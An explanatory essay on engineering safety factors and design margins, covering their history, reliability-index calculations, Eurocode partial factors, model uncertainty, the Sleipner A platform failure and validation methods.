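# Safety factors and design margins as protection against what engineers and AI developers have not modelled

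## What is a safety factor, and what is it meant to cover?

A safety factor is the load at which a structure would fail in a stated way, divided by the load its designers expect it to carry. If a bridge has a safety factor of 2, by its designers' calculations it can carry twice the heaviest load they expect. Engineers apply safety factors to bridges, aircraft and pressure vessels, and toxicologists use similar factors to set acceptable doses of chemicals. The obvious purpose is to leave room for a load somewhat heavier than expected. Engineers disagree about whether a safety factor also protects against mistakes in the calculation and against ways of failing that the calculation left out.

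### Load, strength and failure mechanism

Suppose a steel rod hangs from a ceiling and holds up a machine. The load is the force pulling on the rod, which is the machine's weight plus any extra force it exerts as it starts and stops. The rod's strength is the greatest load it can bear before it fails. If the rod begins to stretch permanently at 25 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of two and a half tonnes) and snaps at 40, its strength is 25 or 40 kilonewtons, depending on whether permanent stretching counts as failure. Permanent stretching, or yielding, and snapping are both failure mechanisms, physical processes by which the rod can stop doing its job. Another is fatigue, in which a small crack grows with each cycle of loading until the rod breaks under a load it has carried thousands of times before.

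If the designers expect a load of at most 10 kilonewtons, the rod has separate safety factors of 2.5 against yielding and 4 against snapping. Neither covers fatigue, which depends on how often the load is applied as well as its size. The philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson writes in *Safe Design* (2006) that in engineering practice a factor typically guards against one mechanism, so a standard may require one factor for permanent deformation and another for fatigue. Some factors compare lifetimes instead of loads, dividing the estimated design life by the actual service life. US Air Force engineers set factors of 1.1 against yielding and 1.4 against breaking for the booster of the X-20, a planned spaceplane, and meant designers to use the two together.

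A safety margin is a difference, whereas a safety factor is a ratio. The rod's margin is 15 kilonewtons against yielding and 30 against snapping. Hansson's example of a margin is air traffic control, which keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart. When the expected load changes, it matters which measure the designer holds fixed. A much thicker rod that carries 100 kilonewtons and yields at 115 has the same 15-kilonewton margin against yielding, but its factor is only 1.15, so a load one fifth higher than expected would stretch it permanently.

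### Limit load and ultimate load

Much of the argument about safety factors uses two terms from aircraft design, limit load and ultimate load. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012), a review for NASA, defines the limit load as the maximum load that engineers expect on the structure. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by the safety factor, which US regulations for large civil aircraft set at 1.5 unless they specify otherwise. Up to the limit load, the airframe must not suffer harmful permanent deformation. Between the limit load and the ultimate load, it may bend permanently but should not break.

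Under this convention, the factor is a requirement for the design, not a measurement of the finished part. If the hanging rod were an aircraft part with a limit load of 10 kilonewtons, its ultimate load would be 15. Suppose the rod actually breaks at 18. An aerospace engineer would still call the factor 1.5 and would report the surplus separately, as a "margin of safety" of 0.2 (18 divided by 15, minus 1). Many engineering textbooks instead divide 18 by 10 and call the factor 1.8. Raju and colleagues set out both conventions, and anyone who compares factors between fields needs to know which one is in use.

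The limit load is also partly a choice. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, describes how military engineers in the early 1930s decided which speeds and accelerations an aircraft should withstand. Covering the most violent manoeuvres on record would have meant designing for loads of 15.75 times the aircraft's weight. The engineers judged that this would add too much weight and reduce performance too much, so they accepted that a pilot could exceed the limit. The "maximum" load in the definition is therefore an agreed limit, and the safety factor has to cover some loads above it.

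### Where the numbers came from

Builders have probably always added some extra strength for safety, but expressing it as a number is more recent. Hansson notes that the earliest use of the term in the Oxford English Dictionary is from 1858, in the textbook *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* by the Glasgow engineer W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a safety factor of 2 for parts in tension. Wilbur Wright wrote to his father in 1900 that he was building his flying machine to hold about five times his own weight.

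American military engineers of the 1920s assumed that their aircraft had a safety factor of about 2, but they had little basis for this because they set no limits on what pilots could do. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled a PW-1 fighter up so sharply that it reached 7.8 times the acceleration of gravity. Its designers had allowed for 8.5, which left a factor of 1.09 on that flight. The Army Air Corps first wrote a factor of 1.5 into its rules in 1930, and only for tails, where engineers computed the load and added 50 percent.

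The evidence for a factor of 1.5 was thin. Tests on another fighter, the PW-9, measured tail loads at about two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed that the factor ought to be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5 and treated the same measurements as support for it. Muller and Schmid think the data could not settle the question. Opinion shifted because aircraft kept flying at two-thirds of their design loads or more without damage. In March 1934 the Air Corps made 1.5 a formal requirement for the structure as a whole. A. Epstein, an Air Corps engineer who had taken part in this work, later called the figure an opinion about what was representative of flying in service.

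The Air Corps already had the factor of 1.5 when it adopted an aluminium alloy that broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which it yielded, so the factor probably did not come from that ratio. Raju and colleagues repeat the explanation that it did, but they name an older alloy, 17ST. Muller and Schmid give 17ST a breaking stress of 55,000 pounds per square inch and a yield stress of 32,000, a ratio of about 1.7.

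Toxicology has a safety factor with a similar history. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting limits for food additives by taking the highest daily dose that does no harm to laboratory animals, per kilogram of body weight, and dividing it by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* treats this as the same method engineers use, with a dose in place of a load. Experts later explained the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by a factor of 10 for differences among humans. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, from the European Union's food safety authority (EFSA), confirms that this explanation came after the number.

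According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, toxicologists chose the hundredfold safety factor arbitrarily and at first assumed that it also protected against several chemicals in food reinforcing one another's effects. If the two factors of ten account for the whole hundred, no margin is left for these combined effects. Anyone who divides a safety factor into parts years after choosing it runs into this problem, as the engineers did.

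### Two accounts of what a factor covers

Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson reports them from papers by F. Knoll (1976) and F. Moses (1997), have safety factors compensate for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw
2. material worse than the designer foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown
5. human error, for instance in the design

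The first two are variations in loads and steels from case to case, which an engineer with enough data could describe by probabilities. Hansson groups the other three as errors in the theory or in its application, and he thinks they are an important reason for having safety factors at all. He argues that it is hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the chance that it is wrong. A safety factor comes from outside the calculation, so it can leave some room for that chance even when nobody can say how large the chance is.

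Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, three NASA structural engineers, give a much shorter list in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, which they wrote to correct what they regard as common misconceptions among their colleagues. They say the 1.5 factor covers loads in service that inadvertently exceed the limit load, and they cite airliners that survived such loads. They say it also covers the extra bending those loads cause, which could itself endanger the vehicle, and parts that are thinner than the analyst assumed but still within the tolerance on the drawing.

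Safety factors have to cover thin parts because a large spacecraft has tens of thousands of structural parts, and nobody can analyse each one at its exact thickness. For parts whose strength was critical, the Space Shuttle's rules required analysts to use the average thickness on the drawing or 1.1 times the minimum, whichever was less. For a sheet that may measure anything from 1.8 to 2.2 millimetres, the analyst would use 1.98. If the factory delivers a sheet that measures 1.8, the safety factor covers the difference of about 9 percent.

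Zipay and colleagues think the people who design and build a structure are responsible for getting everything else right. The factor does not cover errors in the structural analysis or the mathematical model behind it, or a poor design, such as one based on a misunderstanding of the loads. It also does not cover manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes, wrong fasteners or missing parts. If the spare strength happens to save a structure with such faults, they call that serendipity. For the same reason, they reject using a factor of 2.0 as a substitute for testing.

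They also exclude variation in materials, even though weak steel is the textbook reason for having a factor. Their reason is that aerospace engineers have already allowed for this variation by using a deliberately low strength value in the analysis, one that all but a small, stated fraction of the metal should exceed, rather than the alloy's average. Engineers then apply the factor on top of that value, so claiming that it also covers weak metal would count the same allowance twice.

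### How far the accounts conflict

The conflict comes partly from a difference in scope. Hansson describes structural engineering in general, including fields with poor statistics on materials. Zipay and colleagues describe an industry with tested alloys, strict inspection and a strong reason to keep factors low. They estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 cuts an aircraft's structural weight by about 4 percent. An industry that allows for weak metal separately has less need for the safety factor to cover it.

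Whether a safety factor should cover errors in analysis is harder to settle. Suppose the hanging rod has a limit load of 10 kilonewtons and a factor of 1.5, so that it should hold 15, but the analyst has made a mistake and it really holds 12.5. The rod still carries its 10 kilonewtons every day, and in that sense the factor has covered the mistake. But the reserve against overload has shrunk from 50 percent to 25, and a jolt of 13 kilonewtons will snap the rod. Zipay and colleagues object to relying on the reserve to make up for a doubtful model, because it is already meant for overloads, such as those on an aircraft flying through a storm.

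They also argue that because the factor is older than computers, no part of it can be an allowance for the errors of computer models. That is a fair point about software, but engineers made approximations long before they had computers, and the record that Muller and Schmid assembled suggests that the factor's early users had those approximations in mind. The second PW-9 report described the 50 percent as an allowance for imperfect materials, "approximations of analysis" and a general lack of knowledge of loads. In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering centre, considered lowering the factor but kept it after hearing an explanation that connected it with fatigue, "inaccuracies in stress analysis" and variations in the thickness of material. The narrow account therefore seems to work better as a rule for present-day designers than as a history of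 the factor's purpose.

NASA has not settled on one account of what a safety factor covers. Raju and colleagues, also writing for NASA, include the accuracy of the analysis among the things that determine the factor's size, but they exclude uncertainty about external loads, which Zipay and colleagues list first.

| Source of failure | Hansson's list | Zipay and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
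| Loads above the expected maximum | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Material weaker than expected | Covered | Not covered | Ordinary variation only |
| Errors or limits in the analysis | Covered | Not covered | Limits of the method covered |
| Unknown or poorly understood failure mechanisms | Covered | Not on the list | Not covered |
| Mistakes in design or manufacture | Covered | Not covered | Variable workmanship covered |

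Muller and Schmid concluded that the safety factor protects people on board from weak airframes and inadvertent overloads. They wrote that beyond this, nobody knew exactly which variations in design, manufacture and operation it guarded against, or how to quantify them.

The row on failure mechanisms is the only one where both NASA documents disagree with Hansson's list. An imperfect theory of a known mechanism gives the engineer a wrong strength, perhaps 10 or 20 percent too high, and a large enough safety factor can absorb that error. For an unknown mechanism, the engineer has no calculated strength on which to base a factor. A rod with a factor of 4 against snapping has no stated factor against a process its designers never considered, such as corrosion at the upper joint. The thickness they chose for other reasons may delay that process by years or make no difference.

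## How does a safety factor absorb variation in loads and materials?

Engineers designing a hanging rod to hold up part of a roof don't know exactly how much load it will carry or how strong it will be. The load depends partly on the heaviest snowfall of the next fifty years, which they can't predict exactly, and two rods from the same steelworks will break at slightly different loads. But with enough measurements, they can estimate the probabilities of different loads and strengths, and from these calculate how likely the load is to exceed the rod's strength.

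### The reliability index

Let S be the heaviest load on the rod in fifty years and R the rod's strength. Each has a mean, μS and μR, and a standard deviation, σS and σR, which measures how widely the values scatter around the mean. Suppose both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that a rod's strength has no bearing on its load.

The rod fails if R − S is below zero. This difference also follows a normal distribution, and its mean is μR − μS. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is σR² + σS², because the variances of independent quantities add up even for a difference. The number of standard deviations between the mean and zero is therefore

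β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Engineers call β the reliability index. The NASA paper *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification* (Verderaime, 1992) derives it under the name "safety index". The probability of failure is the share of the bell curve below zero, or Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than x.

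Suppose the load has a mean of 100 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 15, and the standard deviation of the strength is 10 percent of its mean. The safety factor here is the mean strength divided by the mean load. With a factor of 1.5, the strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, so β is 50 / √(225 + 225), or about 2.36, and the probability of failure is about 0.9 percent. Raising the factor by a third, to 2, gives the strength a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. Then β is 100 / √(400 + 225), or 4, and the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000, almost 300 times lower than with a factor of 1.5.

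If the factor stays at 2 but erratic snowfall on the roof and a careless steel supplier double both deviations, to 30 and 40, the index falls to 2 and the probability of failure rises to about 2.3 percent. This rod is more likely to fail than the earlier one with a factor of 1.5.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the mean load shows why. If n is the safety factor and V is each standard deviation as a fraction of its mean,

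β = (n − 1) / √(n²VR² + VS²)

β depends on variation as well as on the safety factor. In this model β cannot exceed 1/VR, which is 5 for the careless supplier's steel, however large the factor, because using a thicker rod of the same steel increases the standard deviation of its strength in proportion to the mean. At some point, better quality control raises β more than extra metal does.

In one of Verderaime's examples, which uses data from aluminium welds, the mean strength is only 1.53 times the mean stress. The scatter is small, so β is 3.72 and the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000. But that result depends on four numbers engineers must estimate from limited tests. If the mean strength is 10 percent lower than estimated, the probability rises to 1 in 250. A 10 percent error in the standard deviation of the strength raises it only to about 1 in 5,000. Verderaime concludes that designers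 who want to guarantee 1 in 10,000 should aim for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that predictions from very small samples are useless.

### Why the rarest loads matter most

Extreme loads often do not follow the bell curve. Engineers commonly model the largest of many readings, such as the heaviest snow load of a year, with the Gumbel distribution, which gives more weight to very high values than the bell curve does. The probability that the load stays below s is then exp(−exp(−(s − u)/b)). For a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, b is about 11.7 and u about 93.2.

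Near the middle the two curves are hard to tell apart. The probability of a load above 115 is 16 percent for the normal distribution and 14 percent for the Gumbel. Above 160, it is about 3 in 100,000 for the normal distribution and 3 in 1,000 for the Gumbel. To get the probability of failure, one takes the chance that the load exceeds each possible strength and averages it over all the strengths. With the strength still normal, and its deviation still 10 percent of the mean, the results are:

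| Safety factor | Failure probability, normal load | Failure probability, Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 in 1,000 | 17 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 in 100,000 | 47 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 560 in a billion |

At a safety factor of 1.5, the choice of curve nearly doubles the calculated probability of failure. At a factor of 2 it multiplies the probability by about 15, and at 3 by about 450. So the smaller the calculated probability, the more it depends on the part of the curve with the fewest measurements.

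More data would not help much. Even with complete fifty-year records from fifty similar roofs, the designers would expect about one load above 130 if the normal curve were right and two if the Gumbel were right. Under either curve, they would probably see none above 160. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert body that publishes a model code for such calculations, warns in *Annex D* that settling the type of distribution takes unrealistic amounts of data, although the results may be very sensitive to the type chosen. Its remedy is to standardise the inputs, which makes different engineers' results comparable but not necessarily correct.

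### Characteristic values and partial factors

Most designers never calculate β. Instead, they multiply loads and divide strengths by fixed factors from building codes. They apply these factors to characteristic values, which are deliberately cautious figures for load and strength. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give the usual choices as the strength that 95 percent of specimens exceed and the load that 95 percent of cases fall below. For the rod with a factor of 2, the characteristic strength is 200 − 1.645 × 20, or about 167, and the characteristic load is 100 + 1.645 × 15, or about 125.

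The designer then multiplies the characteristic load by one partial safety factor and divides the characteristic strength by another. The rod passes if its reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, explains how code writers can derive the partial factors from a target β. They look for the design point, the most probable combination of load and strength at which the structure just fails. For normal variables it lies at

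strength = μR − αR β σR

load = μS + αS β σS

where each α is that variable's own standard deviation divided by √(σR² + σS²). For the rod, αR is 20/25, or 0.8, and αS is 15/25, or 0.6. With β at 4, the strength at the design point is 200 − 0.8 × 4 × 20 = 136 and the load is 100 + 0.6 × 4 × 15 = 136. They have to be equal, because this is the point at which the rod just fails. The partial factor for strength is then 167/136, or 1.23, and the partial factor for load is 136/125, or 1.09.

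The product of these is only 1.34, although the rod's mean strength is still twice what the mean load requires. The rest of the factor of 2 comes from the characteristic values, which are already cautious. A code writer cannot work out a separate α for every rod and beam, so the method uses values averaged over a representative set of structures.

### How codes aim at a target

Under the Eurocodes, the European standards for buildings and civil engineering works, engineers multiply permanent loads such as the structure's own weight by a partial factor of 1.35, and variable loads such as wind, snow, people and furniture by 1.5. A beam with characteristic loads of 60 kilonewtons from permanent weight and 40 from people and furniture must therefore be able to carry 1.35 × 60 + 1.5 × 40 = 141 kilonewtons.

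Designers divide a material's characteristic strength by 1.5 for concrete, 1.15 for reinforcing steel, 1.3 for timber and 1.0 for structural steel. Structural steel's margin is in the characteristic strength itself, which is set so low that only about 1 specimen in 10,000 should fall below it, compared with 1 in 20 for concrete or timber. The aerospace engineers who exclude weak metal from their factor of 1.5 do much the same thing, allowing for it in the strength value instead.

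For an ordinary building, the Eurocodes set a target reliability index (β) of 3.8 over fifty years, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target rises to 4.3 where failure would have serious consequences and falls to 3.3 where they would be minor. Codes had no formal targets before 1970, according to a timeline in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023). The US National Bureau of Standards (1980) recommended load factors that its researchers had developed from probabilistic models.

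Calibration means choosing partial factors so that the resulting structures come close to the target. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, checked how well the existing factors do this under the draft rules for the next edition. They set up 810 typical design cases with different materials, ways of failing and mixtures of load. For each case, they sized the structural member to only just satisfy the code, then calculated its β.

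The draft lets each country choose among three rules for combining loads. The rule that came closest to the target gave an average β of 3.74, weighted by how common each type of structure is. Individual values ran from 2.4 to 4.5, so structures that all satisfy the same code had failure probabilities ranging from about 8 in 1,000 to 3 in a million over fifty years. The other two rules gave lower averages, 3.51 and 3.48, with slightly less scatter.

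Part of the unevenness comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for every variable load, although snow and wind are harder to predict than the weight of people and furniture. Köhler and colleagues used a computer to find the separate factors that brought the 810 cases as close as possible to the target. The factor rose to 2.35 for snow, 1.94 for wind and 1.60 for people and furniture, and fell to 1.19 for permanent loads. With these factors, the standard deviation of β across the cases fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

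They call these numbers preliminary and trust the spread between cases more than the absolute values of β, which depend heavily on the assumed distributions. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* makes more cautious recommendations in the same direction, including a slightly larger factor for wind and snow and a lower one for the self-weight of materials that vary little.

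Some numbers in the Eurocodes do not come from a calculation like this. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) reports that researchers on the committees for particular materials still do not generally use reliability-based calibration, probably because they find it too complex.

### Error in the formula itself

Besides the uncertainty in the load and the material, there is error in the formula engineers use to calculate a beam's strength, because the formula is an approximation. Even if they measured the beam's dimensions and material properties perfectly, it would not break at exactly the calculated load.

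Codes can treat this error as one more random quantity. JCSS's *Model Uncertainties* multiplies the calculated result by a factor θ, so that

real strength = θ × calculated strength

Ideally, engineers estimate θ by loading many specimens until they break and dividing each measured strength by the calculated one. The mean of θ shows whether the formula underestimates or overestimates strength on average, and the standard deviation shows how much its error varies between specimens. For steel beams in bending, Köhler and colleagues use a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of only 5 percent of the mean, so a real beam should be 15 percent stronger on average than the formula predicts. For pile foundations, the mean is 1.00 but the standard deviation is 20 percent of the mean. JCSS says that good experiments are often lacking and engineers set these numbers by judgement.

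For timber beams, Köhler and colleagues use a θ with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 percent. If the formula for the rod's strength were equally uncertain, the standard deviation of the strength would rise from 20 to about 28, and β would fall from 4 to about 3.1. If the strength still followed a normal curve, the probability of failure would rise from 3 in 100,000 to about 9 in 10,000. To get β back to 4, the designers would have to raise the safety factor from 2 to about 2.6.

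A safety factor can therefore cover errors in the analysis if someone has estimated their typical size and increased the factor to allow for them. This supports part of Hansson's broad account of what safety factors cover. But θ corrects only slight inaccuracy in one formula for one failure mechanism. Allowing for a wrong or missing model is a different problem. If the designers have no formula for corrosion at the upper joint, for example, there is nothing for θ to multiply.

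### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

If engineers can calculate the probability of failure, why do they still need safety factors? One reason to drop them, as the examples above show, is that structures with equal factors can have very different risks of failure. Verderaime, who considers the probabilistic method superior in principle, complains that engineers choose factors arbitrarily and end up with structures that are too heavy in some places and too weak in others. Köhler and colleagues object to the waste of material, which matters in an industry that uses so much of it.

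Designers can also use probabilities to decide how much safety is worth paying for, which they can't do from a safety factor alone. Vrouwenvelder describes the simplest method, which is to minimise the cost of construction plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. Suppose a collapse of the roof would cost a million euros. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 reduces the expected loss by about 9,200 euros, so it is worth paying up to that much extra for the thicker rod. Raising it from 2 to 3 reduces the expected loss by only another 32 euros.

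The figure of 32 euros assumes a normally distributed load, however. With the Gumbel load, raising the safety factor from 2 to 3 is worth about 470 euros. If the extra steel costs 200 euros, it is worth buying under the Gumbel distribution but not under the normal one, and the designers have almost no data to check which distribution fits.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that, given this kind of uncertainty, probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. They think probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure achieves. In most applications, though, they think the uncertainties are too great for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Clausen and Cantwell see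 safety factors as rules for making decisions with incomplete data, limited time and no exact values for money and lives. Such a rule can be sensible even if it does not find the best possible trade-off.

JCSS responds to the complaint about objectivity by treating the calculated probabilities as degrees of belief held by a group of experts, and agrees that they are not frequencies anyone should expect to observe directly. It argues that judgement is unavoidable and that a probabilistic calculation at least makes the judgement explicit. JCSS does not consider it realistic to go back to plain safety factors because data are scarce. An engineer who picks a factor of 2 without statistics is also guessing how much loads and materials vary, and nobody else can inspect that guess.

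JCSS seems to have the stronger argument for loads and materials that vary in known ways, and the codes have largely adopted its approach. Their partial factors give designers a simple way to apply a probabilistic calculation that someone else has done. Doorn and Hansson's argument is stronger for dangers that nobody has included in the calculation. JCSS itself leaves gross errors out of its numbers and regards them as one of the main reasons why calculated probabilities differ from actual failure rates.

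A safety factor does not necessarily make up for what a calculation leaves out, but calibration can remove protection that the calculation does not include. If the Eurocodes cut the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19, as in Köhler and colleagues' example, a structure that carries almost nothing but its own weight would need about 12 percent less strength. That strength is surplus in the calculation, and removing it saves material. If it had also been protecting the structure against design mistakes or forgotten failure mechanisms, the calculated β would not reflect the loss of that protection.

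## How does an uncertain input differ from a wrong model?

A steel rod 20 millimetres across and 1.5 metres long stands upright and carries 20 kilonewtons on its upper end. Both ends are pinned, meaning that they can rotate but can't move sideways. The steel yields at 250 megapascals, or 250 newtons per square millimetre. A designer who checks the rod for crushing multiplies this by its cross-section of 314 square millimetres and gets a strength of 78.5 kilonewtons. The safety factor is about 3.9.

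The rod will collapse anyway. A long, thin rod under compression bows sideways and gives way well before its steel begins to crush. This mechanism is buckling, and the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out when it happens to a pinned rod:

buckling load = π²EI / L²

L is the rod's length, E is the stiffness of the steel (about 200,000 megapascals) and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. For a round rod of diameter d, I is πd⁴/64, which is about 7,850 mm⁴ here. The rod therefore buckles at about 6.9 kilonewtons, roughly a third of its load.

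If the designer doubts the steel and orders a grade with twice the yield stress, the calculated factor doubles to about 7.9. The rod still buckles at 6.9 kilonewtons, because Euler's formula does not include yield stress and strong steels are barely stiffer than weak ones. For the original steel, with the same scatter as for the hanging rod (10 percent for strength, 15 percent for load), the reliability index β is about 7 and the probability of crushing is about 2 in a trillion. That probability may well be right, but it does not include buckling.

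### Four sources of error

A structural calculation can go wrong in at least four ways, and all of them could affect the rod.

| Source of error | Example for the rod | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain input | The steel yields at 230 megapascals, not 250 | Measuring more samples of the steel |
| Wrong equation for a known mechanism | Euler's formula assumes a perfectly straight rod | Buckling tests on real rods |
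| Mechanism missing from the model | The designer checks only for crushing | A test at full length, or a colleague who thinks of buckling |
| Numerical error | A computer solves the right equations too coarsely | Solving them again more finely |

An uncertain input is a form of parametric uncertainty, in which the designer assumes the form of the model is right but does not know the exact numbers to put into it. Model-form uncertainty covers both wrong equations and missing mechanisms, but a designer can allow for a wrong equation much more easily than for a missing mechanism. For example, real rods are slightly bent, so they buckle somewhat below the load Euler's formula predicts. If tests show that the shortfall is usually around 10 percent, the designer can correct for it, much as building codes do with their model-uncertainty factor θ.

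No such correction would fix the crushing formula, because the right correction depends on the rod's length, which the formula does not include. A rod 10 centimetres long fails at about the calculated load. At 1.5 metres, the true strength is 9 percent of the calculated strength, and at 3 metres it is 2 percent.

Numerical error arises because engineers can't solve the equations for a complicated structure by hand, as they can for a simple rod. They usually use the finite element method, in which a computer divides the structure into small pieces, called elements, and solves simplified equations for each. If the elements are too large or badly shaped, the answer can be far off even when the physics is right.

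### The sinking of Sleipner A

Textbooks often use the Sleipner A gas platform as an example of numerical error. In August 1991 its concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord while workers were lowering it into the water to prepare for attaching the deck. All 14 people on board escaped, but the loss was about 700 million dollars. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues analysed the structure for its designers, and they describe how it failed and what they found in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000).

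The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Small triangular gaps between the cells filled with seawater, and the walls around these gaps had to hold back its pressure. Designers of such platforms keep safety factors low because a base with very thick walls would not float. They were confident enough in their calculations to specify outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. The walls around the gaps had to withstand the pressure of 70 metres of water, or 105 metres with the required safety factor of 1.5, but one of them broke at about 65 metres.

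The finite element analysis had underestimated the shear force at the ends of the wall, which tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, puts the error at about 45 percent, and a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF puts it at 47. If the underestimate was 45 percent, the true force was about 1.8 times the calculated one, more than a safety factor of 1.5 can cover. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper that summarises the investigation, reports that some elements had distorted shapes. The analysts also fitted a curve to the stresses inside the elements and extended it to the edge of the wall, where it gave too low a force.

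The equation for the wall's strength was also wrong. Concrete walls resist shear better when they are also squeezed lengthwise, and Collins and colleagues found that the formula in the Norwegian concrete code greatly exaggerated this benefit. The formula predicted that the wall would fail at 120 metres of water. If that figure assumes the correct shear force, the wall would have met the 105-metre requirement on paper even with a perfect numerical solution. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a 1997 conference paper, also describes two simultaneous errors, but names the layout of the steel reinforcement as the second.

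The wall had no stirrups, the small steel bars that resist shear, at the height where it broke. Collins and colleagues calculate that extending the stirrups upwards from just below would have let it hold about 20 metres more water. The wall would then probably have survived the 70 metres of water with a real safety factor of about 1.2, and the designers might never have discovered either mistake. Formal quality checks had missed both. The replacement's designers went back to hand calculations from the slide-rule era, and had finished the design and built most of the structure before the new computer results arrived.

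### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts often divide uncertainty into chance variation, which they call aleatory, and lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) describes aleatory uncertainty as variation that an analyst with enough samples can represent with a probability distribution. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as people learn more. Wrong equations, missing mechanisms and numerical errors all create epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty in an input can be aleatory, epistemic or both.

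Chance and lack of knowledge are not always easy to separate. After measuring thousands of rods, a factory's engineers can describe the diameters by a distribution, but after measuring only three, they are also uncertain about the distribution itself. The classification also depends on the question. The diameter of the next rod off the line is a matter of chance, but a particular rod on the bench has a fixed diameter that nobody has measured yet.

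The same doubt can also be treated either as a question about the model's form or as an uncertain input. Euler's formula above assumes pinned ends. If the ends are clamped so that they cannot rotate, the rod buckles at four times the load, or 27.6 kilonewtons, and can carry its 20-kilonewton load. Real ends usually lie somewhere in between. A designer who assumes pinned ends is choosing the model's form. Another designer might replace L with KL and let K range from 0.5 (clamped) to 1 (pinned), which makes the end condition an uncertain input. Engineers often handle doubts about a model this way, but they can only add a parameter for a doubt they have thought of.

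### Comparing a prediction with a test

Engineers validate a model by comparing it with measurements to find out how wrong it is. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, distinguish this from verification and calibration, which people often confuse with it. Verification checks whether the computer has solved the model's equations accurately, so a good verification should have caught the finite element error in Sleipner A. Calibration adjusts the model's inputs to make its results fit the data better, and a newly calibrated model still needs validation.

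The American Society of Mechanical Engineers describes a simple form of validation in its standard V&V 20, which it wrote for simulations of fluid flow and heat. The engineer subtracts the measured value D from the simulated value S to get the comparison error E, and then works out how uncertain that comparison is:

E = S − D

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The three terms under the root are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, from the inputs and from the measurement. The model's own error should lie roughly between E − u_val and E + u_val.

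Suppose an engineer tests a rod that Euler's formula predicts will buckle at 6.9 kilonewtons, and it buckles at 6.4, so the difference E is 0.5 kilonewtons. The formula needs no numerical approximation, so u_num is zero. If the engineer knows the diameter to within 1 percent, the prediction is uncertain by about 4 percent, or 0.28 kilonewtons, because the buckling load depends on the fourth power of the diameter. Combining this with a measurement uncertainty of 0.1 kilonewtons gives a validation uncertainty, u_val, of about 0.3. The formula therefore seems to overestimate the strength by between 0.2 and 0.8 kilonewtons. If the engineer knew the diameter only to within 2 percent, u_val would be nearly 0.6, and the same result would be consistent with a perfect formula. Imprecise measurements make a model's errors harder to detect, so a good match is weak evidence for the model unless the validation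 uncertainty is small.

Roy and Oberkampf add numerical errors in full rather than adding their squares. Adding squares makes sense for independent random errors, which partly cancel out, but numerical errors are usually systematic, like those of a badly calibrated thermometer.

### Probability boxes and the area between two curves

Roy and Oberkampf illustrate their method with a wind tunnel that blows air at eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it speeds up, and below 80 kelvin it can condense and damage anything in the tunnel. A single run of their computer model predicts 85.3 kelvin, which leaves a safety margin of 5.3 kelvin. They want 95 percent confidence that the temperature will stay at or above 80 kelvin.

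They begin with the inputs. The temperature of the air before it enters the nozzle varies from run to run around a mean of 1,200 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 40 kelvin, and they treat this as chance variation. The effective radius of the tunnel depends on whether the thin layer of slow air along the wall flows smoothly or turbulently, which nobody has measured. They give the radius a range from 0.13 to 0.14 metres and do not treat any value in it as more likely than another.

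Next they choose ten radii from the range. For each radius they run the model with 100 random starting temperatures and draw a cumulative curve of the fraction of runs that ended at or below each temperature. The outermost curves form the edges of a probability box, or p-box. For any temperature, the box gives a lowest and a highest probability that the air will be that cold or colder. A wider box means more ignorance, and the slope of its edges shows how much chance variation there is.

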